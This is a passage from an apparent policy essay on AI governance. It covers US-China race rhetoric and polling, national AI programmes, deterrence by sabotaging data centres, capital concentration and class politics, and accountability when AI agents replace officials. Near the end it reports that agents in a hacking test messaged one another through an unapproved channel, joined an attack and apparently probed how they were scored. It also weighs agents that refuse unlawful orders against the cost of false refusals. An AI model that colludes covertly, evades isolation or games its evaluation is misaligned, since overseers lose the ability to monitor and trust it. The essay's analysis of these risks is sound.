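American politicians often use competition with China as an argument against regulating AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz's claim that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, and argues that this story limits ambitions for regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to toothless statements of principle. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that supporters of this story include companies seeking government contracts and looser rules, alongside others with sincere concerns.

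Voters seem less persuaded by the story. Change Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that might mean losing the lead to China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority in the firm's 2025 survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. So most voters appear to want both safety and the lead, but choose safety when they have to pick one.

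Americans show moderate support for leading the world in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people more familiar with AI attached more importance to American leadership, even after allowing for age, sex and education.

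These polls don't show how talk of an AI race affects people's opinions, because everyone was asked the same question. To measure that, researchers have to randomly assign people different messages. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in January 2019, describes such an experiment. Most of the messages had little effect, but one about the risks of an arms race led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The experiment is a weak guide to opinion in 2026, since it took place before most people had used a chatbot.

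Focus groups hint at the reasons behind people's answers. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on conservative and liberal Americans. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that some of the conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and that most of these men supported a binding international agreement. That is how people answer in an assurance problem. Someone who cared mainly about staying ahead would have disliked an agreement that bound both countries. But focus groups are small, and agreeing to a treaty in a conversation is easier than accepting its drawbacks.

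### National AI for smaller countries

Many governments outside the United States and China want AI of their own. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres built to train very large models. In April India chose the start-up Sarvam to develop a model for Indian languages using publicly funded computing power. In August South Korea picked five teams to build national models, and in September Switzerland's two federal technology institutes and its national supercomputing centre released an open model called Apertus.

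A country with its own models depends less on foreign firms. Its ministries could inspect the system that drafts their decisions, which would help them find any secret loyalty built into it, and a foreign government couldn't switch it off during a dispute. If dozens of countries had their own models, one or two powers would find it harder to dictate to everyone else.

The obstacle for national AI programmes is scale. The EU's €20 billion for gigafactories is about 3% of what four American companies planned to spend on capital projects in 2026. Most national programmes also buy American chips, which the US government can refuse to license for export. The November export rules cover Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but CNA notes that they exempt companies with headquarters in the United States. A Brazilian company building a national model could therefore face a restriction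 that an American company operating in Brazil would not.

Small countries' national AI programmes probably add little to the race at the frontier, because they are too far behind for the leading countries to see them as a threat. They look more useful as insurance, because a small country could keep its hospitals and tax offices running on a slightly worse model if a larger country cut off its access to better ones. An open-weight model adapted at home may serve this purpose as well as an expensive national one.

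### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists propose using rivalry between states to prevent an AI race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, described what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. If one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and hidden interference in training runs, go on to cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres.

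Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already roughly in this position, because data centres are large and easy to damage. They want governments to stabilise it by agreeing on what would count as escalation and building data centres far from cities. Like Katzke and Futerman, they oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because it could provoke an attack.

The game above shows why this could work. Suppose a state puts a weight of 0.5 on being ahead, so that racing alone is worth 4.5 to it and holding back is worth 4. If sabotage would leave both states with 1, a one-in-seven chance of sabotage lowers the average value of racing to 4. Deterrence could therefore succeed even if most attacks failed. But the saboteur has to know who is racing. If it hit peaceful data centres as often as dangerous ones, states would gain nothing by holding back.

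Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that a government can't easily see how close a rival's model is to superintelligence, or be sure that an attack would set it back for long. With nuclear weapons, by contrast, a missile launch is visible and nobody doubts what a warhead does. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the dangers of superintelligence, argued that the proposal for mutual sabotage needed clearer red lines and better monitoring before it could deter anybody.

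Rendall and colleagues question whether governments would carry out the threat. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But they think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself, and compare the risks leaders might then take to those of the Cuban missile crisis. Deterrence would be weakest early on, when there is still time to stop a project quietly, and most dangerous at the end.

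The best precedent for attacking a rival's AI data centres is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. It didn't start a war, but it didn't stop Iran from enriching uranium either, and within a few years the country had many more centrifuges than before. Iran had no nuclear weapons to threaten with, and the sabotage was secret, so its leaders could play down the damage. If a foreign missile destroyed a data centre in Texas, national pride would make it very hard for an American president to play down the attack.

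### The cosmopolitan alternative

In *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995), the political theorist David Held argued that democracy should extend beyond the nation, so that people have a say in decisions that seriously affect them even when someone in another country makes those decisions. Many decisions about AI are of this kind. A model released in California could put a call-centre worker in Manila out of a job, though neither she nor her government has a vote there. Held proposed adding regional parliaments, stronger international courts and a reformed United Nations as layers of government above existing states, without replacing those states with a world state.

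Robert Dahl, a theorist of democracy, argued in 1999 that international organisations can't be democratic, because ordinary citizens have little influence over foreign policy even in well-run democracies and would have less over officials further away. Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher, argued that most people can debate politics confidently only in their mother tongue, so a world assembly would mostly hear from people who speak English well. Miller objects that a minority would have no reason to trust a majority made up of foreigners.

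Voters in 27 countries elect the European Parliament, which helped pass the EU's AI Act in 2024, so people from different nations can accept common rules for AI. But turnout in that year's election was only about 51%. The EU's budget is around 1% of its members' income, which suggests that Europeans accept joint rules more readily than sharing money on a large scale.

People elsewhere may also be open to common rules. In a survey experiment across seven countries, including China, India and the United States, respondents compared hypothetical packages of AI regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that they preferred international to national regulation, and safety to innovation. But obeying an international rule after losing the vote on it is much harder than supporting a hypothetical one.

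International bodies can also serve national rivalry. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council against safety measures that deny countries technology. Countries without advanced AI have good reason to worry about such measures, but China would also gain if the United States loosened its controls on chips.

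### Evidence that would settle more of the argument

An experiment could separate fear of a rival country from the wish to beat it. Researchers would ask people in several countries whether they supported a costly rule, such as a year's delay before developers release their most powerful models. One group would hear only about the rule, another would also hear that a rival was racing ahead, and a third would hear that the rival had accepted the same rule under inspection. If news of the rival's progress reduced support and the inspected agreement restored it, national loyalty would be compatible with restraint. If support stayed low even with the agreement, people would value being ahead highly, and better inspections wouldn't be enough to win their support.

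Governments give evidence of how much they value cooperation through what they are willing to lose for it. A government that used the US-China channel to report an embarrassing accident before journalists found out would be accepting harm to its reputation in order to cooperate. Refusing an agreement after solving the problem of verification would suggest that a government values cooperation less, especially if its own military advisers thought the agreement safe.

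The argument from trust needs a test in domestic policy. If Miller and Tamir are right, countries with a strong shared identity should be quicker than equally rich countries with a weaker one to tax AI profits and spend the revenue on people who have lost work, and their voters should keep supporting this after a change of government. It would count against nationalism if the same countries excluded large minorities from the payments, or if their leaders kept citing a foreign threat to delay the tax.

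## How class division affects the ability to govern AI

Citizens who trust one another as members of a nation can still disagree about who should gain from AI. The owners of a company that automates call centres usually want different rules from the people who answer the phones. A government may struggle to pass any rule when the two sides have similar power, and may pass only the rules the owners want when the owners have much more power.

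Karl Marx defined class by ownership. Capitalists own factories, machines and other means of production, while workers have to live by selling their labour. Max Weber thought market position mattered too. Two people who own nothing can have very different prospects if one has a rare skill, so he put them in different classes.

Marx would class a lawyer who earns $300,000 a year and rents her flat as a worker, while Weber would class her as privileged because her skill earns a high income. If an AI model starts drafting contracts as well as she does, her skill loses its market value and Marx's description becomes more useful. A plumber may then earn more than she does until robots can do plumbing. AI could therefore change which workers earn the most for some years while widening the gap between all workers and the owners of capital.

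### Who owns capital

Capital is distributed much less equally than wages. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, puts it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and estimates that it is well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. In 2023 the richest 1% of American households owned 54% of those shares and the poorest half owned 1%.

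About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half of the population holds roughly half of what it owns in property, usually homes. Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house is one of the worst assets to own during a leap in automation, because it contributes nothing to making computers or robots.

The essay takes its title from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which argued that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated unless wars or taxes interrupt the process. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A bakery with one baker gains little from a third oven, so as owners build more ovens, each oven earns less and bakers become more valuable. The rich could therefore keep saving without taking an ever larger share of national income.

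A robot that can do everything a baker does removes this limit, because every new oven can come with its own baker. Almost all income would then go to whoever owned the ovens and robots. If everyone saved the same share of income and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel think inequality would settle at a very high level, perhaps a Gini of 0.95. But rich people usually save a larger share of their income and can make investments closed to small savers, so their share of income would keep growing.

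Over a long period, even a small difference in returns changes how wealth is divided. The richest tenth of the world's adults hold 75% of its wealth, according to World Inequality Database figures that The Insider quotes. The table starts from that figure and assumes everyone else's capital grows by 5% a year.

| Yearly growth of the richest tenth's capital | Everyone else's share after 50 years | After 100 years |
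|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 25% |
| 6% | 17% | 11% |
| 8% | 8% | 2% |

In every row, everyone else's wealth is more than eleven times larger after 50 years. So inequality could grow without limit while most people with savings became rich by today's standards. People with no savings would still have none, and they would have no wages to save from.

### Replies to Trammell and Patel

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht asks whether labour's share of income will go to zero, and whether a global tax on capital would then be the only way to contain inequality. The answer to the first question depends on whether any important job still needs a person. If people insist on human nurses and machines make everything else cheap, families will spend a larger share of their income on nursing, and labour's share could rise. Trammell and Patel accept this reasoning, but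 expect machines to become a close enough substitute in every field that customers won't pay much more for a person.

Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated key assumptions. One is that today's owners would keep their property through an enormous upheaval. A contributor to *Gradual Disempowerment* doubts this in a comment under the essay. He expects AI systems to know much more than people about which new assets are worth buying, and to end up owning nearly everything.

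New fortunes also displace old ones. Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg, for example, didn't inherit theirs. Trammell and Patel answer that this turnover depends on human founders and would stop if the entrepreneurs were AI systems that rich families owned and passed on.

The essay's claim about closed investments is easier to check. The share of American corporate capital in private firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and the essay gives AI start-ups as the clearest case of gains that ordinary savers can't reach. Anthropic went public in November 2026, after the essay appeared, so anyone with a brokerage account can now buy its shares, but at a price that already reflects the years of fastest growth.

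Mordecai Kurz, an economist at Stanford, blames monopoly more than capital itself. In *The Market Power of Technology* (2023), he argued that innovators gain market power from their inventions and keep it by buying up rivals unless the government stops them. His 2026 book, *Private Power and Democracy's Decline*, extends the argument to politics. If he is right, competition policy could prevent much of the concentration. It would do less in the world Trammell and Patel describe because, as Carvalho argues, owners could stop needing workers even without a monopoly.

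### What robots did to voting

Years before ChatGPT, researchers were studying the political effects of industrial robots, which mostly replaced manual workers. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen compared American electoral districts and found that those with more exposure to robots gave Donald Trump substantially more support in 2016, even after accounting for trade and immigration. They estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and the presidency, if exposure to robots had not risen in the years just before the election. Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so a modest effect would have been enough to change the result.

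Because district averages can't show whose vote changed, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated which job each person would probably have had before robots arrived, based on age, sex, education and region. Current jobs could be misleading, because a man who lost his place on an assembly line might now be a security guard and would look safe from robots. To measure each person's exposure, they combined this estimate with how easily machines could do the job and how fast the person's country was installing robots. People with more exposure were more likely to support the radical right, and the result held after controlling for hostility to immigrants and fear of losing status.

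Workers threatened by automation may support the radical right, even though left-wing parties promise more redistribution, because they blame something else for their problems. In *No Rage Against the Machines*, the political scientist Baobao Zhang describes three survey experiments in which she told American workers how many jobs automation threatened. They believed her, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change.

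Workers who vote for populist leaders in anger at losing their jobs can make AI harder to govern. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), by the UN economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato, argues that populist leaders and large technology firms both dislike independent regulators and courts, though for different reasons. These workers' votes may therefore help to weaken the agencies that could restrain the companies automating their jobs.

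Office workers had a different experience. Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll followed British workers from 1997 to 2017 and found that computers raised the pay of those with middling or higher education. These workers then voted more, and became more likely to support the Conservatives and whichever party was in government. So for two decades technology gave manual and professional workers opposite reasons to vote, which is good evidence that their division prevents joint action.

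### Could AI bring manual and professional workers together?

AI threatens many of the college-educated workers who gained from computers. Pew Research Center estimated in 2023 that 27% of American workers with a bachelor's degree were in the jobs most exposed to AI, compared with 12% of those with only a high-school diploma. In Pew's 2025 surveys, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use.

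Office workers who fear for their jobs and manual workers who have already lost theirs may not want the same things, though some writers hope they now will. An accountant might want a rule that only a certified human can sign an audit, which does nothing for a laid-off welder. Professions such as medicine and law already have licensing bodies that could win this kind of protection, and most manual workers have nothing similar. Robots could also reach warehouses and building sites years after AI agents reach offices, so the two groups might again suffer at different times.

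People who fear AI may not act on that fear. Researchers in Vienna and Munich reported in 2026, using data on more than 37,000 people in 38 countries, that Europeans who expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged on technology. Experiments in Britain and the United States that led some participants to think of AI as a replacement for workers had similar results. If this holds outside surveys, the people with the most reason to demand rules for AI may be among the first to stop making political demands.

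All this evidence concerns what people expect, because few have yet lost a job to AI. Nobody has repeated for AI agents the study Anelli and his colleagues did on robots. That would require voting data from several elections, covering people whose exposure to AI agents differed for reasons unrelated to their politics.

### A vote on billionaires

A partial test came in November 2026, when Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of billionaires, many of whom made their money in technology. Voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). A union of healthcare workers had proposed it and the state's labour federation supported it, but the teachers' association and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, opposed it. Hospital workers and teachers are both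 mostly salaried employees, and the opponents said they were worried about the state budget and how the money would be shared out, so this may not be a split between professional and manual workers, though it looks like one.

Voters were less divided by income than their organisations' positions might suggest. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *California Prop. 40 fails* reports an Associated Press voter poll in which about half of people with household incomes under $100,000 supported the tax, and close to six in ten of those with higher incomes opposed it. The gap between young and old was wider, with most voters under 30 in favour and about seven in ten of those over 65 opposed. One self-described independent, an auto-glass technician near Sacramento, wished billionaires had less money but still planned to vote against the tax.

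A committee opposed to the tax raised more than $333 million, about ten times the $33.5 million that supporters raised. Ynetnews' *The ‘Avengers’ won* describes weekly conference calls in which about two dozen donors or their representatives pressed one another to give more. They kept billionaires out of the advertisements and showed emergency workers instead. The state's analysts had expected the tax to raise tens of billions of dollars. Even if it had raised only $20 billion, the donors spent less than 2% of that to stop it. Eighty people with that much at stake can organise much more easily than millions who would each gain a little.

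Trammell and Patel predict that redistribution will become easier as income shifts from work to capital, provided democracy survives. They reason that there would be no need to reward effort, and that people think inherited wealth is less deserved than wages. California's voters instead extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000 and approved a measure that bans future state taxes on financial assets, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. If capital becomes the main source of income, that ban will protect most of what there is to tax until voters repeal it. But people in 2026 still live mainly on wages, and they might vote differently if they didn't.

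Trammell and Patel also think citizens could keep some power after their work had lost its value, because the ability to cause destruction might remain widespread. The commenter from *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that a biological weapon would endanger people far more than it would endanger a state running on machines, and that a government would have a strong reason to control any population able to threaten it. His objection seems right. Citizens who bargained by threatening a plague would also give everyone else a reason to support the surveillance that Bostrom described.

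### The Paris summit

On 21 November, less than three weeks after the California vote, the French economist Gabriel Zucman held a summit in Paris against what he calls the international oligarchy. More than 100 researchers signed its manifesto, among them Daron Acemoglu, whose model of revolt explains why elites share power. Brecha's *Manifiesto contra la oligarquía internacional* reprints a short version. The richest 0.0001% of the world's population had wealth equal to 3% of world GDP in 1987 and 17% in 2026, it says, and they use it to buy media companies and finance campaigns. (Wealth accumulates over many years and GDP is one year's output, so this isn't a share of everything the world owns.)

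The manifesto proposes a minimum tax on the very rich, protection for journalists, and international, non-private ownership of AI companies. Zucman told AFP that because these companies absorb humanity's knowledge, it wouldn't be absurd for them to belong to all humanity as a non-profit foundation (La Nación's *El economista que propone gravar a los multimillonarios*). He didn't say how a foundation would acquire companies that states are competing to keep within their borders.

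*Համաշխարհային ձախ ուժերը Փարիզում հավաքվել են* (2026), from the Armenian site Mitk, reports that politicians, union leaders and professors filled a Paris theatre for almost twelve hours, but that most of the politicians were out of power. Spain's prime minister and New York's mayor sent video messages. One signatory wrote in IPS Journal that forcing governments to act would take popular mobilisation on a far greater scale. The summit shows that many well-known intellectuals want to unite office and factory workers in one movement, but not whether the workers want to join, and the California result isn't encouraging.

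### Too many would-be elites

In *End Times* (2023), Peter Turchin argues that states become unstable when ordinary people's living standards stagnate while the number of people seeking elite positions grows much faster than the number of positions. He calls this surplus of candidates elite overproduction. Some disappointed candidates turn against the system and use their education, contacts and money to lead the discontented. In a 2013 article, he noted that the number of American lawyers had tripled since the mid-1970s, to 1.2 million, while the population grew by 45%.

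Turchin puts this into a formula for political stress:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

MMP measures how ready the masses are to mobilise, EMP measures how fiercely elites compete, and SFD measures the state's financial distress. Because the three are multiplied together, a state with badly paid workers but contented elites would stay fairly calm.

AI could quickly raise the middle term in Turchin's model, competition for elite positions. The jobs most exposed to AI are often those in which graduates begin professional careers, and employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in these jobs is already well below that of their peers. A generation that had studied for positions that no longer existed would be the group Turchin worries about. If AI also removed most senior positions, the shortage of positions would be far worse than any he has studied. His theory would predict trouble from the same cause under any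 form of government, including China's.

In 2010 Turchin predicted in the journal *Nature* that instability would peak in the United States and western Europe around 2020. The riot at the US Capitol in January 2021 made him famous. But one good forecast is weak support for his method, which has serious weaknesses. Nobody can observe elite competition directly, so he uses substitutes such as the number of lawyers or the price of attending Yale, and a researcher who already knows when the unrest happened can choose substitutes that fit. His index multiplies three terms, which compounds errors. If each term is 25% too low, the index is less than half its true value, and if each is 25% too high, it is almost double. American history also has very few peaks of unrest to test the method against.

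His theory leaves out what disappointed elites do with their anger. Some of them may demand the rules on AI that other people need. Instability might also allow reforms that comfortable elites would have blocked, as happened in the United States in the 1930s.

### Rich countries and their middle classes

Wealth seemed to protect democracies from class conflict in the twentieth century. Adam Przeworski and his colleagues studied countries from 1950 to 1990 and found that a democracy could expect to last about eight years if income per person was below $1,000 (in 1985 dollars), 33 years if it was between $2,000 and $4,000, and 100 years if it was between $4,000 and $6,000. No democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976, when income per person was $6,055.

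Przeworski argues that democracies survive in rich countries because even the losers of an election live comfortably, and a fight for power would put that at risk. This depends on income reaching the losers. In Trammell and Patel's world, average income could be enormous while people without capital had almost nothing, so a country might look safe on Przeworski's measure even though many of its people had little to lose. His own data support this concern. Democracies in which inequality was falling had an expected life of about 84 years, against about 22 where it was rising, though he had inequality figures for only some of the countries.

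Even the income threshold looks less reliable now. By 2019, V-Dem no longer classified Hungary as a democracy, although it was much richer than Argentina had been. Przeworski's figures mostly describe democracies that ended suddenly, but no army seized power in Hungary, and an elected leader can weaken the courts without most voters having to risk their comfort.

Barrington Moore gave the middle class a larger role. "No bourgeois, no democracy", he wrote in *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966), which compares how countries such as England, France, Japan and China modernized. He meant an independent class of merchants and manufacturers, strong enough to stand up to kings and landlords. Salaried accountants aren't bourgeois in this sense, and AI might weaken them while strengthening the owners of firms.

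In *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992), Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens disputed Moore's emphasis. They found that the working class had pushed most consistently for democracy, while the middle class supported it when that served its interests and sometimes welcomed dictators. Bryn Rosenfeld found in *The Autocratic Middle Class* (2020) that middle-class people in former Soviet countries supported democracy less if they worked for the state. This matters if AI destroys private professional jobs and governments respond by hiring the people who lost them, because people with only one possible employer have good reason not to oppose it.

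### The people who build AI

Employees of AI companies have had unusual influence over how AI is used. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Both campaigns succeeded because the employees who signed would have been very hard to replace.

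Employees of AI companies have a mixed class position. They sell their labour, as Marx's workers do, but they also have the strong bargaining power that Weber associated with scarce skills, and many own shares in their company. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, a planned sale of employees' shares depended on the company staying intact, so both loyalty and self-interest gave employees reason to support his return. Employees may be more willing to oppose a military contract than a decision that would make them rich.

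Employees of AI companies published another open letter in July 2026. Such letters will probably have less influence if AI does more of the research. If a company could keep developing models for a year with a tenth of its staff, a walkout by the rest would only be an inconvenience, and those who stayed would be the people its chief executive trusted most.

This gives employees a reason to bargain now for things that will outlast their influence, such as a legal right to report dangers to a regulator or a seat on the board. An agreement to consult staff gives them little protection once the company no longer needs them. They could also ally with less powerful workers, but a very highly paid researcher and a warehouse picker would have to see themselves as members of the same class.

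### What would show that class division blocks reform

The failure of a popular reform is, on its own, weak evidence of owners' influence. Zucman cites polls in which 86% of French people supported his minimum tax, yet it did not get through parliament. Owners' influence may be the reason, but supporters may not have cared enough about the tax to change their vote, or legislators may have feared that capital would leave the country.

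Researchers could test whether owners' power blocks AI rules by tracking many proposals. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page did this for 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002. They found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy, while those of the affluent and of organised business had a large one. Critics replied that the two income groups agreed on most of the questions, so few cases show whose preferences prevail. A similar study of AI rules would need proposals on which owners and workers clearly disagree, such as whether a firm must negotiate with its staff before replacing them with AI agents. If rules that most manual and professional workers supported kept failing when owners opposed them, but passed when owners didn't care, the owners' power would be the obstacle.

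Testing the claim that workers' own divisions are to blame requires different evidence. Sweden has separate union confederations for manual, white-collar and professional workers, while Austria has a single confederation for nearly everyone. If division among workers prevents reform, it should be easier for Austria to pass AI rules that cover both groups, and countries with separate unions should pass rules that protect only the professions. Two countries are too few to settle this, but the comparison could include a few dozen.

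Polls could test how easily a coalition of office and warehouse workers would split. Researchers might ask both groups about a rule that protects them all, after telling half of each group that the rule would help the other group more. Much lower support among those told this would suggest that opponents could split the coalition with an advertisement, much as donors in California avoided a contest between billionaires and everyone else by featuring emergency workers in their advertisements.

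## Keeping officials and AI developers accountable when AI agents do their work

Owners and workers can fight over which AI rules a legislature passes, but officials carry out those rules, and they may soon leave much of that work to AI agents. Voters control officials through routine safeguards. A minister answers questions in parliament, a tribunal can overturn a caseworker's decision, and a journalist can find out who signed a document. These safeguards developed when people did all the work, and they depend on that more than they seem to.

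### What democratic control assumes

People need time to examine a decision before it does much harm. In a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government began using a computer program in 2015 to find people who had supposedly received too much welfare. It took each person's yearly income from tax records, assumed they had earned the same amount every fortnight, and demanded money back if that didn't match what they had reported. The assumption was wrong for anyone with irregular work. By late 2016 the program was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as the number of cases staff had previously checked in a year. A tribunal member ruled in 2017 that debts calculated this way were invalid. The government did not appeal, but it kept using the method until late 2019, by which time it had raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

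Robodebt used simple arithmetic and made the same mistake in every victim's case. An AI agent that weighs dozens of details in each case could make errors that follow no obvious pattern, which a tribunal would take longer to notice.

Officials also have to be able to refuse orders. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. The prosecutor still lost his job, but the refusals showed the public that something was badly wrong, and within two weeks the uproar forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. An AI agent with the authority to process dismissals would have carried out the order, without a resignation to alert the public.

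Finally, records have to identify a person who can answer for a decision. The royal commission into Robodebt found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method didn't comply with the law. It could find this out because people had written and received the advice, and the commission could question them under oath. If separate AI agents had drafted the policy, checked it and sent the letters, the commission might have had a complete log of their work without finding anyone who had decided to go ahead.

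### Government as a loop of information

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes government as a loop. Citizens send in votes, complaints, appeals and comments. Institutions turn these into decisions, then publish the results and the reasons for them, which citizens use to decide what to demand next. The draft identifies seven ways AI could break this loop, even if every AI system behaved well in each conversation.

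AI assistants can affect what citizens believe before they contact the government. If millions of people draft their arguments with a few similar models, the range of arguments narrows, partly because developers train models to give uncontroversial answers. An assistant that remembers its users and tailors its answers to please them may also harden the views they already hold. People could end up using the same phrases while disagreeing more stubbornly. Nobody else sees these conversations, so a rival can't correct a slanted answer the way one newspaper can correct another.

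Congestion, when an agency receives more letters than its staff can read, is easier to observe. The effort of writing normally prevents it. After the 2020 election, though, activists flooded American election offices with records requests, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to take staff away from running elections to answer them. AI agents could produce such floods with almost no human effort, and every letter could be different and reasonable.

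Filtering out comments written by AI agents would only partly help. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 comments from people and 99,000 that agents wrote without anyone's involvement. Its software catches 99% of the agents' comments and wrongly rejects 5% of the people's, leaving 990 from agents and 950 from people. More than half of what the staff read would still come from agents, and 50 people's comments would go unread. A stricter filter would wrongly reject more people's comments. Some of the extra letters also benefit democracy, because a claimant who writes badly can now send a good appeal with AI help.

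The same imbalance affects public information. In January 2024, an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a fake recording of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The calls were cheap to make, but tracing them took an investigation across several states.

The remaining threats concern who answers for decisions. Officials can't cross-examine a model as a lawyer cross-examines a witness, because the reasons it displays may not be the ones that produced its answer. The model may decide millions of cases, and trade secrets may keep a court from examining it. A government that buys a model also gets the developer's rules about what the model will discuss or refuse. A ministry may never notice that its software always frames housing policy in one way, whereas a country that loses access to SWIFT, the network banks use for international payments,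 knows that somebody is putting pressure on it. The last threat is the loss of citizens' bargaining power, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think is more dangerous now because AI could weaken all four of Mann's sources of power at once. In the past, people who had lost out economically could still organise politically.

Better-behaved models wouldn't solve all of this, because even a perfectly honest model would make it easy to flood an agency and would replace workers just as thoroughly. The draft's evidence is weaker on how much damage has already happened. It finds all seven problems "already visible, to varying degrees", but it mostly gathers earlier studies and doesn't measure whether any government has become less responsive.

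### Records that a court could use

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want public AI systems to keep a record of every decision, including the information the agent received, its model version and instructions, the software it used and how uncertain it was. Officials should also test explanations by changing the facts. If a benefits agent gives high income as its reason for refusing a claim, an auditor can rerun the claim with a lower income. If the agent still refuses, its explanation was wrong.

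They would tie these duties to how much power an AI system has. A court could let a model draft internal memos fairly freely, but if the model began recommending bail or sentences, the court would have to tell defendants, keep full records, have a judge approve each recommendation, and allow appeals. This would work only if judges had time to disagree with the model, unlike the benefits official with forty files a day.

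Separate records for each agent can also miss what agents do together. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, and that hundreds of them had joined the attack. The incident shows that agents can form a network without anyone's permission. It is poor evidence that agents in a tax office would conspire, because these agents were taking part in a hacking test and METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how it was scored. Still, a government that wants to know who made a decision has to monitor communication between its agents as well as the work of each one.

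A more pessimistic view is that records and appeals only delay the loss of control, because people who rarely make decisions lose the ability to judge them. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulated this and found that human capacity to govern fell past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years without safeguards and in 25 to 35 years with them. These numbers follow from equations Sahoo chose, and no data from real institutions support them. The worry is still reasonable, since pilots who rely on autopilot can lose some of their skill at flying by hand. Sahoo proposes that people make some important decisions slowly and without an AI recommendation, and that legislatures protect the budgets for this work. A court might, for example, have its judges decide one case in ten without AI. This would be slower, but the court would learn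 how often its judges and its software disagreed.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

AI agents that replace officials might refuse unlawful orders in their place. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should build agents to refuse to break important laws even when the person in charge tells them to. Governments could test agents for this before buying them, and legislatures could forbid governments to use agents that failed. A president who wanted to rule unlawfully would then still have to find people willing to help.

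Relying on AI agents to refuse illegal orders is difficult because such orders are rare. Suppose a government's agents receive a million orders a year, ten of which are illegal. If they refuse nine of the ten illegal orders and one in a thousand lawful ones, they will wrongly refuse about 1,000 orders, and fewer than 1% of their refusals will be justified. Officials would soon assume that any refusal was a mistake and demand a way to override it, which someone plotting to seize power could also use.

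Agents would raise fewer false alarms if they refused only a short list of orders that almost no honest government gives, such as arresting members of parliament, firing on an unarmed crowd or destroying records that a court has asked for. They could send any other order that looked doubtful to a human lawyer.

Even an AI agent with perfect legal judgement can't protect a country from a leader who changes the law first. When Hungary forced out judges by lowering their retirement age, law-following agents would have processed the retirements. European courts later found that the change breached EU law, but by then most of the judges had gone. Agents' refusal to break the law is therefore better suited to stopping a sudden coup than the slow dismantling of courts and elections.

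Armies and governments also have to be willing to buy agents that can refuse, and the American government spent much of 2026 punishing a supplier for something close to it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

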